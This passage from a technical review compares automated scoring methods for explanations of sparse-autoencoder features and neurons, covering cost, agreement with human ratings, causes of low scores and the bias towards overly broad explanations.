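Both tests are better at topics than at particular tokens. One Gemma feature was active on words such as "plus", and its explanation described logical operators and conjunctions. The explanation scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence about installation costs isn't close in meaning to a description of conjunctions. Another feature's explanation, which mentioned direction, movement and progression, scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation. Most of the feature's activating sentences mentioned motion, but the simulator picked the wrong words in them.

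### The versions in SAEBench and on Neuronpedia

Many published scores come from two ready-made versions of these tests. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included a form of detection in a suite of eight measures for comparing SAEs. It tests 1,000 features per SAE and uses GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer. For each feature, the scorer gets 14 unmarked excerpts in random order:

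- ten random ones;
- two with the feature's highest activations;
- two drawn from its lower activations, with stronger ones more likely to be picked.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the explainer works from 15 excerpts, separate from the 14 used for scoring. The scorer replies with the numbers of the excerpts it predicts are active, or "None". The score is plain accuracy over the 14.

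This makes SAEBench scores look higher than detection scores from a balanced test. If none of the random excerpts activates the feature, a scorer that always answers "None" is right on 10 of 14, for an accuracy of 0.71. Plain accuracy can also hide differences between explanations:

| | Activating excerpts found | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "None" | 0 of 4 | 0 of 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
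| Narrow explanation | 2 of 4 | 0 of 10 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Slightly broad explanation | 4 of 4 | 2 of 10 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

A single answer changes a feature's score by 0.07, so the scores are more useful as an average over 1,000 features than as grades for individual features. SAEBench also uses the average. *DLM-Scope* (2026) follows a similar protocol, again with GPT-4o mini and plain accuracy, for a diffusion language model, which generates text by refining it in steps rather than from left to right.

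Neuronpedia's score is balanced accuracy. According to its description, the test uses 10 excerpts from each of 10 levels of activation and 100 non-activating ones. The stored runs that Chen examined for one GPT-2 SAE were much smaller, with 20 activating excerpts and 5 non-activating ones per feature, so a wrong answer on a non-activating excerpt lowers the score by 0.1, compared with 0.025 for an activating one. Chen also recomputed the scores of 1,001 stored runs from the individual answers, and 112 differed from the score on the website.

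### What the tests cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features with 100 excerpts each:

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Llama 70B as scorer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
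| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring would cost about $50, since it needs only 4,000 input tokens per feature and a small model. Token prices change, but the cost ratios between the tests mostly follow from the token counts. Detection uses about a sixth as many input tokens as all-at-once simulation and about a thirtieth as many as token-by-token simulation.

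Most of detection's cost comes from repeated text. Of its 17,000 input tokens, 11,900 come from sending the same instructions and worked examples in all 20 calls. A service that charges less for repeated text would lower the cost, but the table doesn't include that discount. The test Paulo and colleagues ran on their own features used 200 excerpts and would cost twice as much.

The table may understate how much less detection costs than simulation. Llama and Claude gave similar scores on detection and fuzzing, but Claude gave higher scores on simulation, with a median of 0.33 against 0.29. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the cost of detection on Llama, the cheaper model ($588), with that of simulation on Claude ($31,500). Specialised scorers can reduce the cost of detection further. Chen puts it at $58 per 100,000 features with Jev, for the same number of excerpts.

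### Agreement with human ratings

A cheap test is useful only if its scores match what people would call a good explanation. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations against 700 contexts in total. For each context, the rater chose one of four options:

1. The explanation has nothing to do with the text.
2. It is vaguely related to the text.
3. It is incomplete, but what it describes is present.
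4. It describes the activation of the tokens.

The researchers averaged each explanation's ratings over at least five contexts, then computed the rank correlation between these averages and each test's scores. Separately, they compared the tests with one another on 800 explanations.

| Test | Rank correlation with human ratings | Rank correlation with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 |
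| Simulation | 0.60 | – |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The top three methods are too close to rank with confidence. With 81 explanations, a correlation of 0.59 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, which includes the figures for fuzzing and simulation. The rating scale may also favour fuzzing, because the scale's top option is about which tokens activate, and fuzzing tests tokens directly. The drop to surprisal and embedding is too large to explain in this way.

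Raters and scorers were also doing different tasks, which probably lowered all five correlations. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, gave people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same task. Each saw four excerpts that activated a feature and one that didn't, with tokens marked in all five, and had to pick the odd one out. Over 105 features, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.83. This shows that a language model and a person can agree closely on which features have a recognisable pattern, but it doesn't measure the quality of explanations, because the task doesn't use any.

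### Which test to use

For most purposes, detection is the best method to start with. It takes little compute and works with any model that can return text, even one that doesn't provide token probabilities. Van der Ben and colleagues also found it the most stable of the four measures they compared.

Fuzzing is worth adding to detection when the explanation makes a claim about particular words. Running both tests with Llama 70B costs $1,264 per 100,000 features, about a third as much as all-at-once simulation. Fuzzing shouldn't be the only test, despite its high correlation with human ratings, because van der Ben and colleagues found that its scores are inconsistent when the test is repeated.

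Simulation is still the right choice when the strength of the activation matters. Neither detection nor fuzzing can check the difference in strength in an explanation such as "weakly active on any legal text and strongly active on court rulings." Simulation is also the only test of the three that produces activations to put back into the subject model. Since it takes more compute than the other two, it makes sense to run it on a small set of features that have already passed them.

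Embedding scoring suits early work, such as comparing explainer prompts or finding the worst explanations in a large set. Its scores match human judgments too weakly to guide decisions about individual features. Surprisal scoring is harder to recommend because its scores match human judgments about as poorly, have a rank correlation of 0.79 with embedding scores, and require two passes of a large base model over every excerpt.

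Comparing a new SAE with published SAEBench results requires following the SAEBench test format exactly, including plain accuracy and the mix of ten random and four activating excerpts. The meaning of an accuracy cut-off also depends on this mix. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* kept only explanations with a detection accuracy above 0.7 before analysing their wording. That threshold removes explanations that do little better than chance on a balanced test, but a scorer that never picks anything would pass it on SAEBench's 14 excerpts, with an accuracy of about 0.71.

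## How high scores run and how to trace a low one

A score of 0.6 is high in simulation, where averages with prompted simulators mostly lie between 0.15 and 0.4. As a balanced accuracy it is poor, because guessing gives 0.5. The two scales can be compared directly for a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of activating and silent excerpts and the same error rate on both:

correlation = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

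A balanced accuracy of 0.6 then means a correlation of only 0.2 between the scorer's answers and the truth. A correlation of 0.6 requires a balanced accuracy of 0.8.

### OpenAI's first results

The first large set of scores was low. Of the 307,200 GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI explained in 2023, a little over 1,000 (about one in 300) had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Most of these high-scoring neurons weren't very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many neurons that looked interesting. Atkinson and Feucht report an average top-and-random score of 0.147 in layer 10, close to the mean of 0.160 that Chen recomputed on 400 neurons.

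Scores depended on both the explanation and the neuron. Explanations that Bills and colleagues collected from human contractors scored higher than GPT-4's, and GPT-4's scores rose when it proposed counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Scores fell in later layers and dropped sharply for larger subject models, but rose when the researchers trained subject models with a different activation function.

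The largest gain came from replacing single neurons with directions, which are weighted mixes of neurons. The researchers started from a random direction in layer 10 and had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations. They then held the simulated activations fixed, adjusted the weights to raise the correlation between simulated and actual activations, and repeated the cycle. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, better than about 98.5% of the neurons.

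### SAE features against neurons

Paulo and colleagues put features and neurons through the same tests, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. Since neurons are rarely silent, they counted only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token. These are the median balanced accuracies:

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
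| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Untrained SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Scores vary widely within an SAE. For the larger Gemma SAE, the middle half of the detection scores runs from 0.63 to 0.85, so a feature that scores 0.6 is in the bottom quarter.

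Simulation scores for Gemma features have a median of about 0.3. In 2026, Chen used Jev as the simulator and got a similar average, 0.331, for 49 GPT-2 small features on ordinary text. An 8-billion-parameter open model averaged only 0.194 on the same kind of text.

### Four possible causes

A low score may be due to the test set, the scorer, the unit or the explainer. Changing one at a time while keeping the others fixed, starting with the easiest to change, can show which is responsible.

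| Cause | What to vary | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The test set is poor | The test excerpts, their number and their length | The score moves a lot, or there are few activating excerpts |
| The scorer can't use the explanation | The scorer, or the way it answers | The same explanation scores higher |
| The unit has no short description | Nothing: test the unit without an explanation | A strong model can't pick out the activating excerpts even after seeing examples |
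| The explainer missed the pattern | The explainer, its examples or the explanation | The unit passes the test without an explanation, and a new explanation scores higher |

The size of the drop doesn't identify the cause. Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 70B with other explainers, and separately with other scorers:

| Change from Llama 70B in both roles | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
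| No change | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 8B explains | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet explains | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| People explain | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Llama 8B scores | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Llama 8B lowers the medians by the same amount in either role, so someone who uses one small model for both can't tell from a low score which role it did badly.

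### Checking the test set

The first step in tracing a low score is to count the feature's activating examples. In Paulo and colleagues' sample of 10 million tokens, cut into 256-token stretches, 15% of the features in the larger Gemma SAE never activated, and 30% activated at most 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the figures fell to 1% and 15%, so a feature that looks rare may activate more often on different text. For features that activated often enough, the choice of text made little difference, with median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76.

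Too few activating examples can also hide a bad explanation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a feature that activates only on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither. An explanation that mentions only Socrates then gets perfect accuracy, because the scorer correctly predicts "inactive" every time.

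The next step is to score the same explanation again on new excerpts, since scores shift between runs even when nothing else changes. Scoring strong and weak activations separately also helps. Explanations written from a unit's strongest examples are less accurate on its weaker ones, so they score lower on a test with many weak activations. This is a real limit of the explanation, but it is a different problem from the explanation being wrong.

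Finally, try longer excerpts. Paulo and colleagues used 32 tokens and expected to do badly on features that depend on more context than that.

### Changing the scorer

For detection and fuzzing, using a scorer stronger than Llama 70B gains little, but using a much smaller one lowers the scores. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared scorers on the related task of rating whether a text contains the concept that an explanation describes, with GPT-4o's ratings as the standard. Of the texts that GPT-4o rated as clearly containing the concept, Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters agreed on 21%, 70%, 86% and 93%, respectively. The researchers advise against using models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

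Even a capable scorer can mishandle a careful explanation. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a 2026 comparison, had interpretability researchers explain 27 features of Gemma 2 2B by hand, with the help of test prompts and interventions. They set these explanations against those of Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the standard pipeline, and those of an agent, a language model that could run experiments on the feature before answering. Their summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. However, the 58% is a detection score, and the other two figures are averages over three tests. The matching figures are:

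| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts still come last, but their average is 16 points below Delphi's rather than 26. Their embedding score, which depends only on similarity of meaning, is nearly as high as the others', so they evidently found the right subject matter. They fell behind in the two tests where the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to turn an explanation into yes-or-no answers.

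For one feature, an expert listed "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and said which word in each phrase the feature was active on. This explanation scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Anyone using the expert's explanation would accept an excerpt containing "so far", so the scorer probably caused the low score. Another expert explanation, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5%. An irrelevant explanation would score about 50%, so a score this low suggests that the scorer used the explanation but applied it backwards.

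Some low expert scores weren't caused by scorer errors. One expert wrote that a feature anticipates a next word related to applications. That explanation scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. The expert may well have been right about the feature's role, but detection doesn't test that.

Two checks can separate these cases. One is to have a person apply the explanation to the same excerpts. The other is to compute an AUROC from the scorer's token probabilities. If the AUROC is much higher than the balanced accuracy, the problem is the scorer's cut-off.

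### Testing the unit without an explanation

If a new test set and a better scorer don't raise a low score, the unit itself may be the problem. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test checks the unit directly because it uses no explanation. They asked people and Claude to pick the odd one out of five excerpts. Four are 32-token excerpts that activate the feature, all from the same tenth of its activation range. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and about as many of its tokens are marked as in the other excerpts, chosen at random. The score is the average accuracy over all ten parts of the activation range, and guessing gives 20%.

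On 105 features from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small open model, people averaged 64% overall and 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. People mostly did better than the language models, so the models weren't finding patterns too obscure for people to see.

The evaluating model has to be strong. Llama 8B got only 27% right, and its scores correlated with people's at 0.52, compared with 0.76 for Llama 70B. The number of questions also matters, because with 50 questions guessing can score between about 9% and 31%. A feature that scores 28% may therefore have no visible pattern.

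Intruder accuracy correlates more strongly with fuzzing scores than with detection scores. When people did the intruder test, the correlations were 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection. When a language model did it on 50 Gemma features, they were 0.83 and 0.67. The closer match with fuzzing is expected, because both tests mark tokens.

If intruder accuracy is high but the explanation score is low, this suggests the explainer is at fault, provided the scorer has passed its own check. Low intruder accuracy means the rater could not see a pattern in the feature's excerpts. Some of these features may still have a clear effect on the model's output, and others may depend on text outside the 32 tokens.

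However, a good result doesn't guarantee that one short phrase can explain the feature. Suppose a feature has two clear and unrelated meanings, each accounting for half of its activations. Half the time, the four activating excerpts split three to one, and the rater has to guess between the lone excerpt and the intruder. In all other cases, the intruder is obvious. Accuracy is then ½ × 1 + ½ × ½, or 75%, but an explanation that covers only one meaning misses half of the activating excerpts.

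### Finding what the explanation missed

When the unit passes, the explanation needs work. FADE can narrow down the fault with three measures of how well an explanation fits a unit's activations. (A fourth, faithfulness, tests the effect of changing the activation.)

**Clarity** tests whether someone could use the explanation to activate the unit. A language model writes texts that fit the explanation, and the program compares the activations on them, a_c, with those on random natural texts, a_n:

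clarity = |2 × P(a_c > a_n) − 1|

The probability in the formula is an AUROC, so a clarity of 0 is chance and a clarity of 0.57 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. Because the formula takes an absolute value, an explanation also scores well if its texts reliably *lower* the activation.

**Responsiveness** uses the same formula on natural texts only. A language model rates how clearly each text expresses the concept, and the program drops the borderline cases.

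**Purity** uses the same ratings to measure whether the unit activates strongly only on texts that contain the concept. The program sorts the texts from highest activation to lowest and computes the average precision. For each text that contains the concept, it calculates the share of texts up to and including that one that contain the concept, then averages these shares. If only the first and third texts contain the concept, purity is (1 + ⅔) / 2, or 0.83.

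Puri and colleagues show how the measures separate different faults:

| Pattern | Example | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The feature is active on the expression "under someone's belt", and the explanation is "belt" | The explanation is close but not specific enough |
| Low responsiveness and purity | The explanation covers far more than the feature does | The explanation is too broad |
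| Low purity, though the explanation fits the main concept | Unrelated texts activate the feature as well | The unit has several meanings |
| Low clarity and purity | The feature is active on "each" and on many unrelated common words | The unit is hard to describe |

Comparing several explainers gives further evidence of whether the problem is with the explainer or the feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collects explanations from Llama, GPT-4o mini and Gemini for each feature and groups the phrases that agree. A person first looks for a pattern in the activating excerpts, then checks whether any explainer found it. If there is a visible pattern but no explainer found it, the problem is with the explainers, and the person records whether the explainers missed something in the wording or in the context. If there is no visible pattern and the explainers disagree, the problem is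 with the feature.

Kim and colleagues also check for pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily, such as two that respond to different mathematical terms. Each feature looks fine alone, but no short description can capture the boundary between them. Agreement between explainers is weaker evidence than it seems, because three language models can easily make the same mistake.

### Getting a better explanation

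The examples often need changing more than the explainer does. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples were all about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. An explanation based on those examples scored 0.74 on detection. One based on examples from the whole activation range also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and scored 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples were about food and leftovers, and the explanation based on them scored 0.89. The explanation based on the whole range was a vague statement about prepositions and articles, and scored 0.54. Either kind of explanation can score higher, so it is worth generating both and scoring them on the same test.

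Adding more examples has a small effect. Going from 10 to 40 raised the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, and 60 gave no further gain.

Some patterns are hard for language models to see, whichever examples they are given. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features by hand and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the next word, three were unreadable and two were wrong. One of the wrong explanations described "short substrings", but the feature was active on tokens ending in "u".

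Agents can test such guesses before settling on one. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an agent write some prompts that should activate a feature and others that shouldn't, look at the results and revise its explanation up to four times. The original explanation of one feature was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French.

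Overall, a revised explanation ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five explanations were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time, so these rates don't show that a typical revision improves the explanation.

Agents also cost far more than one-shot explanations. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature and did no better than Delphi. On one feature it rephrased its explanation 45 times to gain two percentage points, without running another experiment.

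### Units with several meanings

If a unit scores low because it is polysemantic, a list of explanations may help. *NeuronScope* breaks a long first description into separate conditions, groups the similar ones and refines one explanation per group, using a trained simulator to choose among up to 40 candidates. It found two to three groups per neuron in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and about five in Llama 3.1 8B. Average layer scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, including a gain of 0.05 to 0.10 from refinement.

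The method tunes each explanation to its own group of texts, so these scores aren't for whole neurons and can't be compared with the 0.147 for GPT-2 XL, which also came from a different simulator. The groups can also overlap in meaning. For one Llama neuron, the three explanations were the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution, and the names of any towns, which include most of the other two.

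A fairer test is to give the scorer the whole list and use excerpts from the unit's full range. For a feature with two equally common meanings, a perfect scorer would get a balanced accuracy of (0.5 + 1) / 2, or 0.75, if given only one of them, and 1 if given both. If the longer list doesn't raise the score, the extra meanings are probably not real.

### Do units or explainers set the ceiling?

Detection and fuzzing scores depend more on the units being explained than on the explainer. With the same explainer and scorer, the median detection score rises from 0.59 for Gemma's neurons to 0.74 for its features, and from 0.53 to 0.83 for Llama's. Replacing the weakest explainer with the strongest adds only 0.05, and people do no better than Llama 70B. The intruder test also supports this, since it predicts fuzzing scores well without using any explanation.

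Parkhamchuk and Payne's data are consistent with Delphi scoring close to the ceiling. Taking the best of the three explanations for each feature gives an average of 85.5%, less than two points above Delphi alone. Scores vary much more between features. The best explanations averaged 91.6% for features where a single token accounted for at least half of the total activation, and 76.7% for features where no token accounted for a tenth, though each group had only five features. Delphi can't have been quite at the ceiling, because a simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent.

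The case that explainers cause low scores is stronger in tests that need precision. In simulation, explanations written by people had a median score of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for Claude's. Puri and colleagues raised the average clarity of one set of Gemma features from 0.43 to 0.57 just by replacing the explanations on Neuronpedia with their own, though they had used FADE to tune their prompts. The explainers in Paulo and colleagues' comparison date from 2024, and newer models may find patterns that those missed.

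The two kinds of test give opposite results for larger SAEs. Detection scores for Gemma 2 9B rose with the number of features, but in Puri and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, clarity fell from 0.57 with 16,000 features to 0.46 with 65,000. Text that activates a narrower feature is probably easier to tell apart from random text, but the feature is probably harder to describe precisely enough to write new text that activates it.

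A neuron with a detection score of 0.55 is unlikely to gain much from a better explainer, but a feature with the same score and an intruder accuracy of 80% probably will.

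## Why overly broad explanations score well

An explanation can get a high score even if it covers far more text than the feature responds to. EleutherAI illustrates this with a feature that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" has perfect recall, because every text that activates the feature contains the word. Its precision is low, because "bus stop" and "stop the car" also contain the word but don't activate the feature. An explanation that mentions only "don't stop" has perfect precision but misses every "won't stop".

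Detection easily exposes the narrow explanation because the test includes activating excerpts with "won't stop", which the scorer rejects. It exposes the broad explanation only if some non-activating excerpts contain "stop", and hardly any do when they are drawn at random from ordinary text.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, cite an example from OpenAI's 2023 study. They say the study found a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and that an explanation covering every "stop" still got a high simulation score. They expect this problem of overly broad explanations scoring well to grow as SAEs get larger, because the features become rarer and more specific.

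### The arithmetic of random negatives

Suppose a feature is active in 1 of every 10,000 contexts, and its explanation fits 10, including the one where the feature is active. The explanation's precision is then 10%. The other 9 contexts it fits are false alarms among the 9,999 non-activating contexts, so a test with 100 random non-activating excerpts will contain on average 100 × 9/9,999 ≈ 0.09 false alarms.

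A scorer that applies the explanation without mistakes accepts all the activating excerpts and, on average, 0.09% of the non-activating ones. Its expected balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.9991) / 2, or 0.99955. In 91% of such tests, it accepts no non-activating excerpts and scores exactly 1.

More generally, let γ be the share of contexts in which the feature is active, and suppose the explanation fits k times as many. Then

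precision = 1 / k

balanced accuracy = 1 − (k − 1)γ / (2(1 − γ))

The frequency γ appears only in the second formula. For rare features it is so small that even a large k barely lowers the score. With k = 10:

| Feature active in | Precision | Expected false alarms per 100 random negatives | Chance of no false alarm | Expected balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 contexts | 0.10 | 9.1 | under 0.01% | 0.9545 |
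| 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 40% | 0.9955 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 91% | 0.99955 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 99% | 0.999955 |

The explanations in all four rows are equally bad, but the score approaches 1 as the feature gets rarer. Gao and colleagues expect this effect from larger SAEs.

Narrow explanations lose much more. An explanation that covers only half of the activating contexts scores 0.75. For the feature that is active in 1 of 10,000 contexts, a broad explanation would have to fit about 5,000 times too many contexts to score that low. This matters when someone generates several explanations and keeps the highest-scoring one. An explanation whose only error is missing 5% of the activating contexts scores 0.975 and ranks below the one that is wrong nine times out of ten.

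Real scorers also make mistakes. If a scorer wrongly accepts even two or three random excerpts in 100, those errors hide a loss of 0.00045.

The result depends on which non-activating excerpts the test contains. If half of them had "stop" in some other phrase, a perfect scorer would accept all of that half, and its balanced accuracy would be (1 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.75. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also finds that automatic explanations tend to be too broad, and it uses non-activating texts chosen for their similarity to the activating ones.

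### The same bias in simulation

Simulation has the same weakness when half of the test consists of the unit's strongest examples. Huang and colleagues show this with a neuron that is active only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test uses five top excerpts and five random ones. The top excerpts all contain "2000", and the simulator correctly predicts activity there. The mistake shows only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If a share n of all texts does, the probability of that is

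1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

Suppose a neuron responds only to mentions of the year 2000, but its explanation says it responds to both 2000 and 2001. If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, a test that uses five random texts has about a 0.5% chance of including one, so the explanation can get a perfect correlation in the other 99.5% of tests. On a test set with equal numbers of sentences about 2000 and 2001, its precision would be 0.5.

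The calculation leaves out counterexamples that may appear in the top excerpts, which would help the test. For example, texts that mention 2000 often mention 2001 as well. This depends on the concept, since a text with "don't stop" is less likely to also contain "bus stop".

### An audit of 300 high-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues checked how far this matters in practice. They took a random 300 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL explanations with a simulation score of at least 0.8. (They count about 1,700 such explanations, more than the "over 1,000" that OpenAI reported.) For each one, they built two sets of test sentences:

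- **For precision,** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. For "color-related words", for example, the sentences would contain names of colours. The researchers then checked whether the neuron was active on those words.
- **For recall,** they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and kept the surrounding sentences. GPT-3.5 then decided whether each token fit the explanation.

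They also checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the incorrect and ambiguous ones. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because its input isn't split into individual letters, so they used a program instead for explanations about spelling.

The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, is their harmonic mean:

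F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score averaged 0.56, compared with 0 when explanations were paired with random neurons. So the explanations contained real information, but on average the neuron did not activate on about a third of the examples that should have activated it.

The correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1, but all 300 explanations had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow makes any correlation hard to detect. The audit shows that an explanation scoring 0.9 is no more reliable than one scoring 0.8, but it included no low-scoring explanations, so it leaves open whether a score of 0.8 is better than one of 0.2.

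The threshold for counting a neuron as active also affects both figures. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. This raises precision, since even a barely positive activation counts as a correct prediction, and 0.64 is low for a threshold this lenient. The same threshold can lower recall, because OpenAI's explanations were based on the strongest activations and a neuron may be weakly active on many other things.

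This is also why explanations that had passed a test biased towards recall had a recall of only 0.50. The test is biased towards explanations that cover the strongest activations, and these explanations can still miss most of the weaker ones.

One neuron's explanation, "days of the week", was both too broad and too narrow. The days that failed to activate the neuron were ones without "on" before them, and the explanation left out this context. It also left out "Google" and "Facebook", which consistently activated the neuron when they followed "on". Another neuron, with the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active on "major" and "enormous" as on "minor" and "tiny".

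Explanations about the form of words had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. This may be because a spelling pattern has clearer limits than a topic. The same study also intervened on neurons while the model ran, which tests a different claim.

The audit covers neurons, and there is less direct evidence for SAE features. EleutherAI gave a language model 300 explanations of GPT-2 features and asked it to write ten texts for each that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the texts didn't activate the feature. Overly broad explanations would cause this, but so would a model that wrote poor examples. The test can also miss broad explanations. If a feature activates only on "don't stop" and its explanation is "the word *stop*", the model might happen to write only sentences with "don't stop".

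*SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a method for training explainers, describes a feature that responded to code in Dart, a programming language for building apps. Neuronpedia's explanation of the feature was about web development instructions, and texts written from that explanation produced no activation. Web development is close enough to Dart for the explanation to look right beside the feature's top examples.

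### Two tests for the measures themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, asked which measures can detect an overly broad explanation. They describe every test of this kind with two lists of numbers, one giving the unit's activation on each input and the other recording whether the explanation fits that input. A measure is a formula that compares the two lists, so one can study the formula separately from the scorer.

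Their introductory example is a neuron that is active on pets. In a test with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it is active on the dogs and the cat. They compare precision and recall with intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of inputs where the explanation fits and the neuron is active, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

The last two columns below extend the example to balanced accuracy, first on the same six pictures and then with 994 pictures without animals added:

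| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | Balanced accuracy, 6 pictures | Balanced accuracy, 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.998 |

"Pet" has the same recall as "animal" and the same precision as "dog", but the highest IoU of the three. It also has clearly the highest balanced accuracy on six pictures, where "animal" does no better than chance. When the test also includes 994 landscapes and buildings, the balanced accuracy of "animal" is almost as high as that of "pet" and well above that of "dog". Precision, recall and IoU don't change, because they ignore inputs where the unit is inactive and the explanation doesn't fit.

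Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests. Both start from the correct labels for a unit, which list the inputs that fit the right explanation.

- **The Missing Labels test** removes half of the positive labels at random. This imitates an explanation that is too narrow.
- **The Extra Labels test** adds positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many. This imitates an explanation that is too broad.

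The score should fall in both cases. A measure passes if, in both tests, its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. This must hold for real units and for simulated units that are active on between one in 10,000 and half of the inputs.

Only five of the 18 measures pass: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all possible cut-offs for a graded rating. F1 and IoU always rank explanations in the same order. Although cosine similarity passes, adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations can make cosine similarity useless.

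The table gives the percentage of real units whose score fell as it should:

| Measure | Missing Labels, all settings | Extra Labels, all settings | Extra Labels, GPT-2 small | Extra Labels, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
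| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 10% | 9% |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | 44% | 49% |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | 48% | 51% |

The usual measures for detection (balanced accuracy and AUROC) and for simulation (top-and-random correlation) all fail the Extra Labels test.

### Why AUROC and top-and-random correlation fail

For balanced accuracy, the earlier formula with k = 2 gives a drop of γ / (2(1 − γ)). If the unit is active on one input in 1,000, the drop is 0.0005, below the threshold of 0.001. AUROC has the same problem because it compares activating and non-activating inputs in pairs. Doubling the number of positive labels for such a unit affects only about one in 1,000 non-activating inputs, so the activating input still scores higher in nearly every pair. F1, by contrast, falls from 1 to 0.67 however rarely the unit is active.

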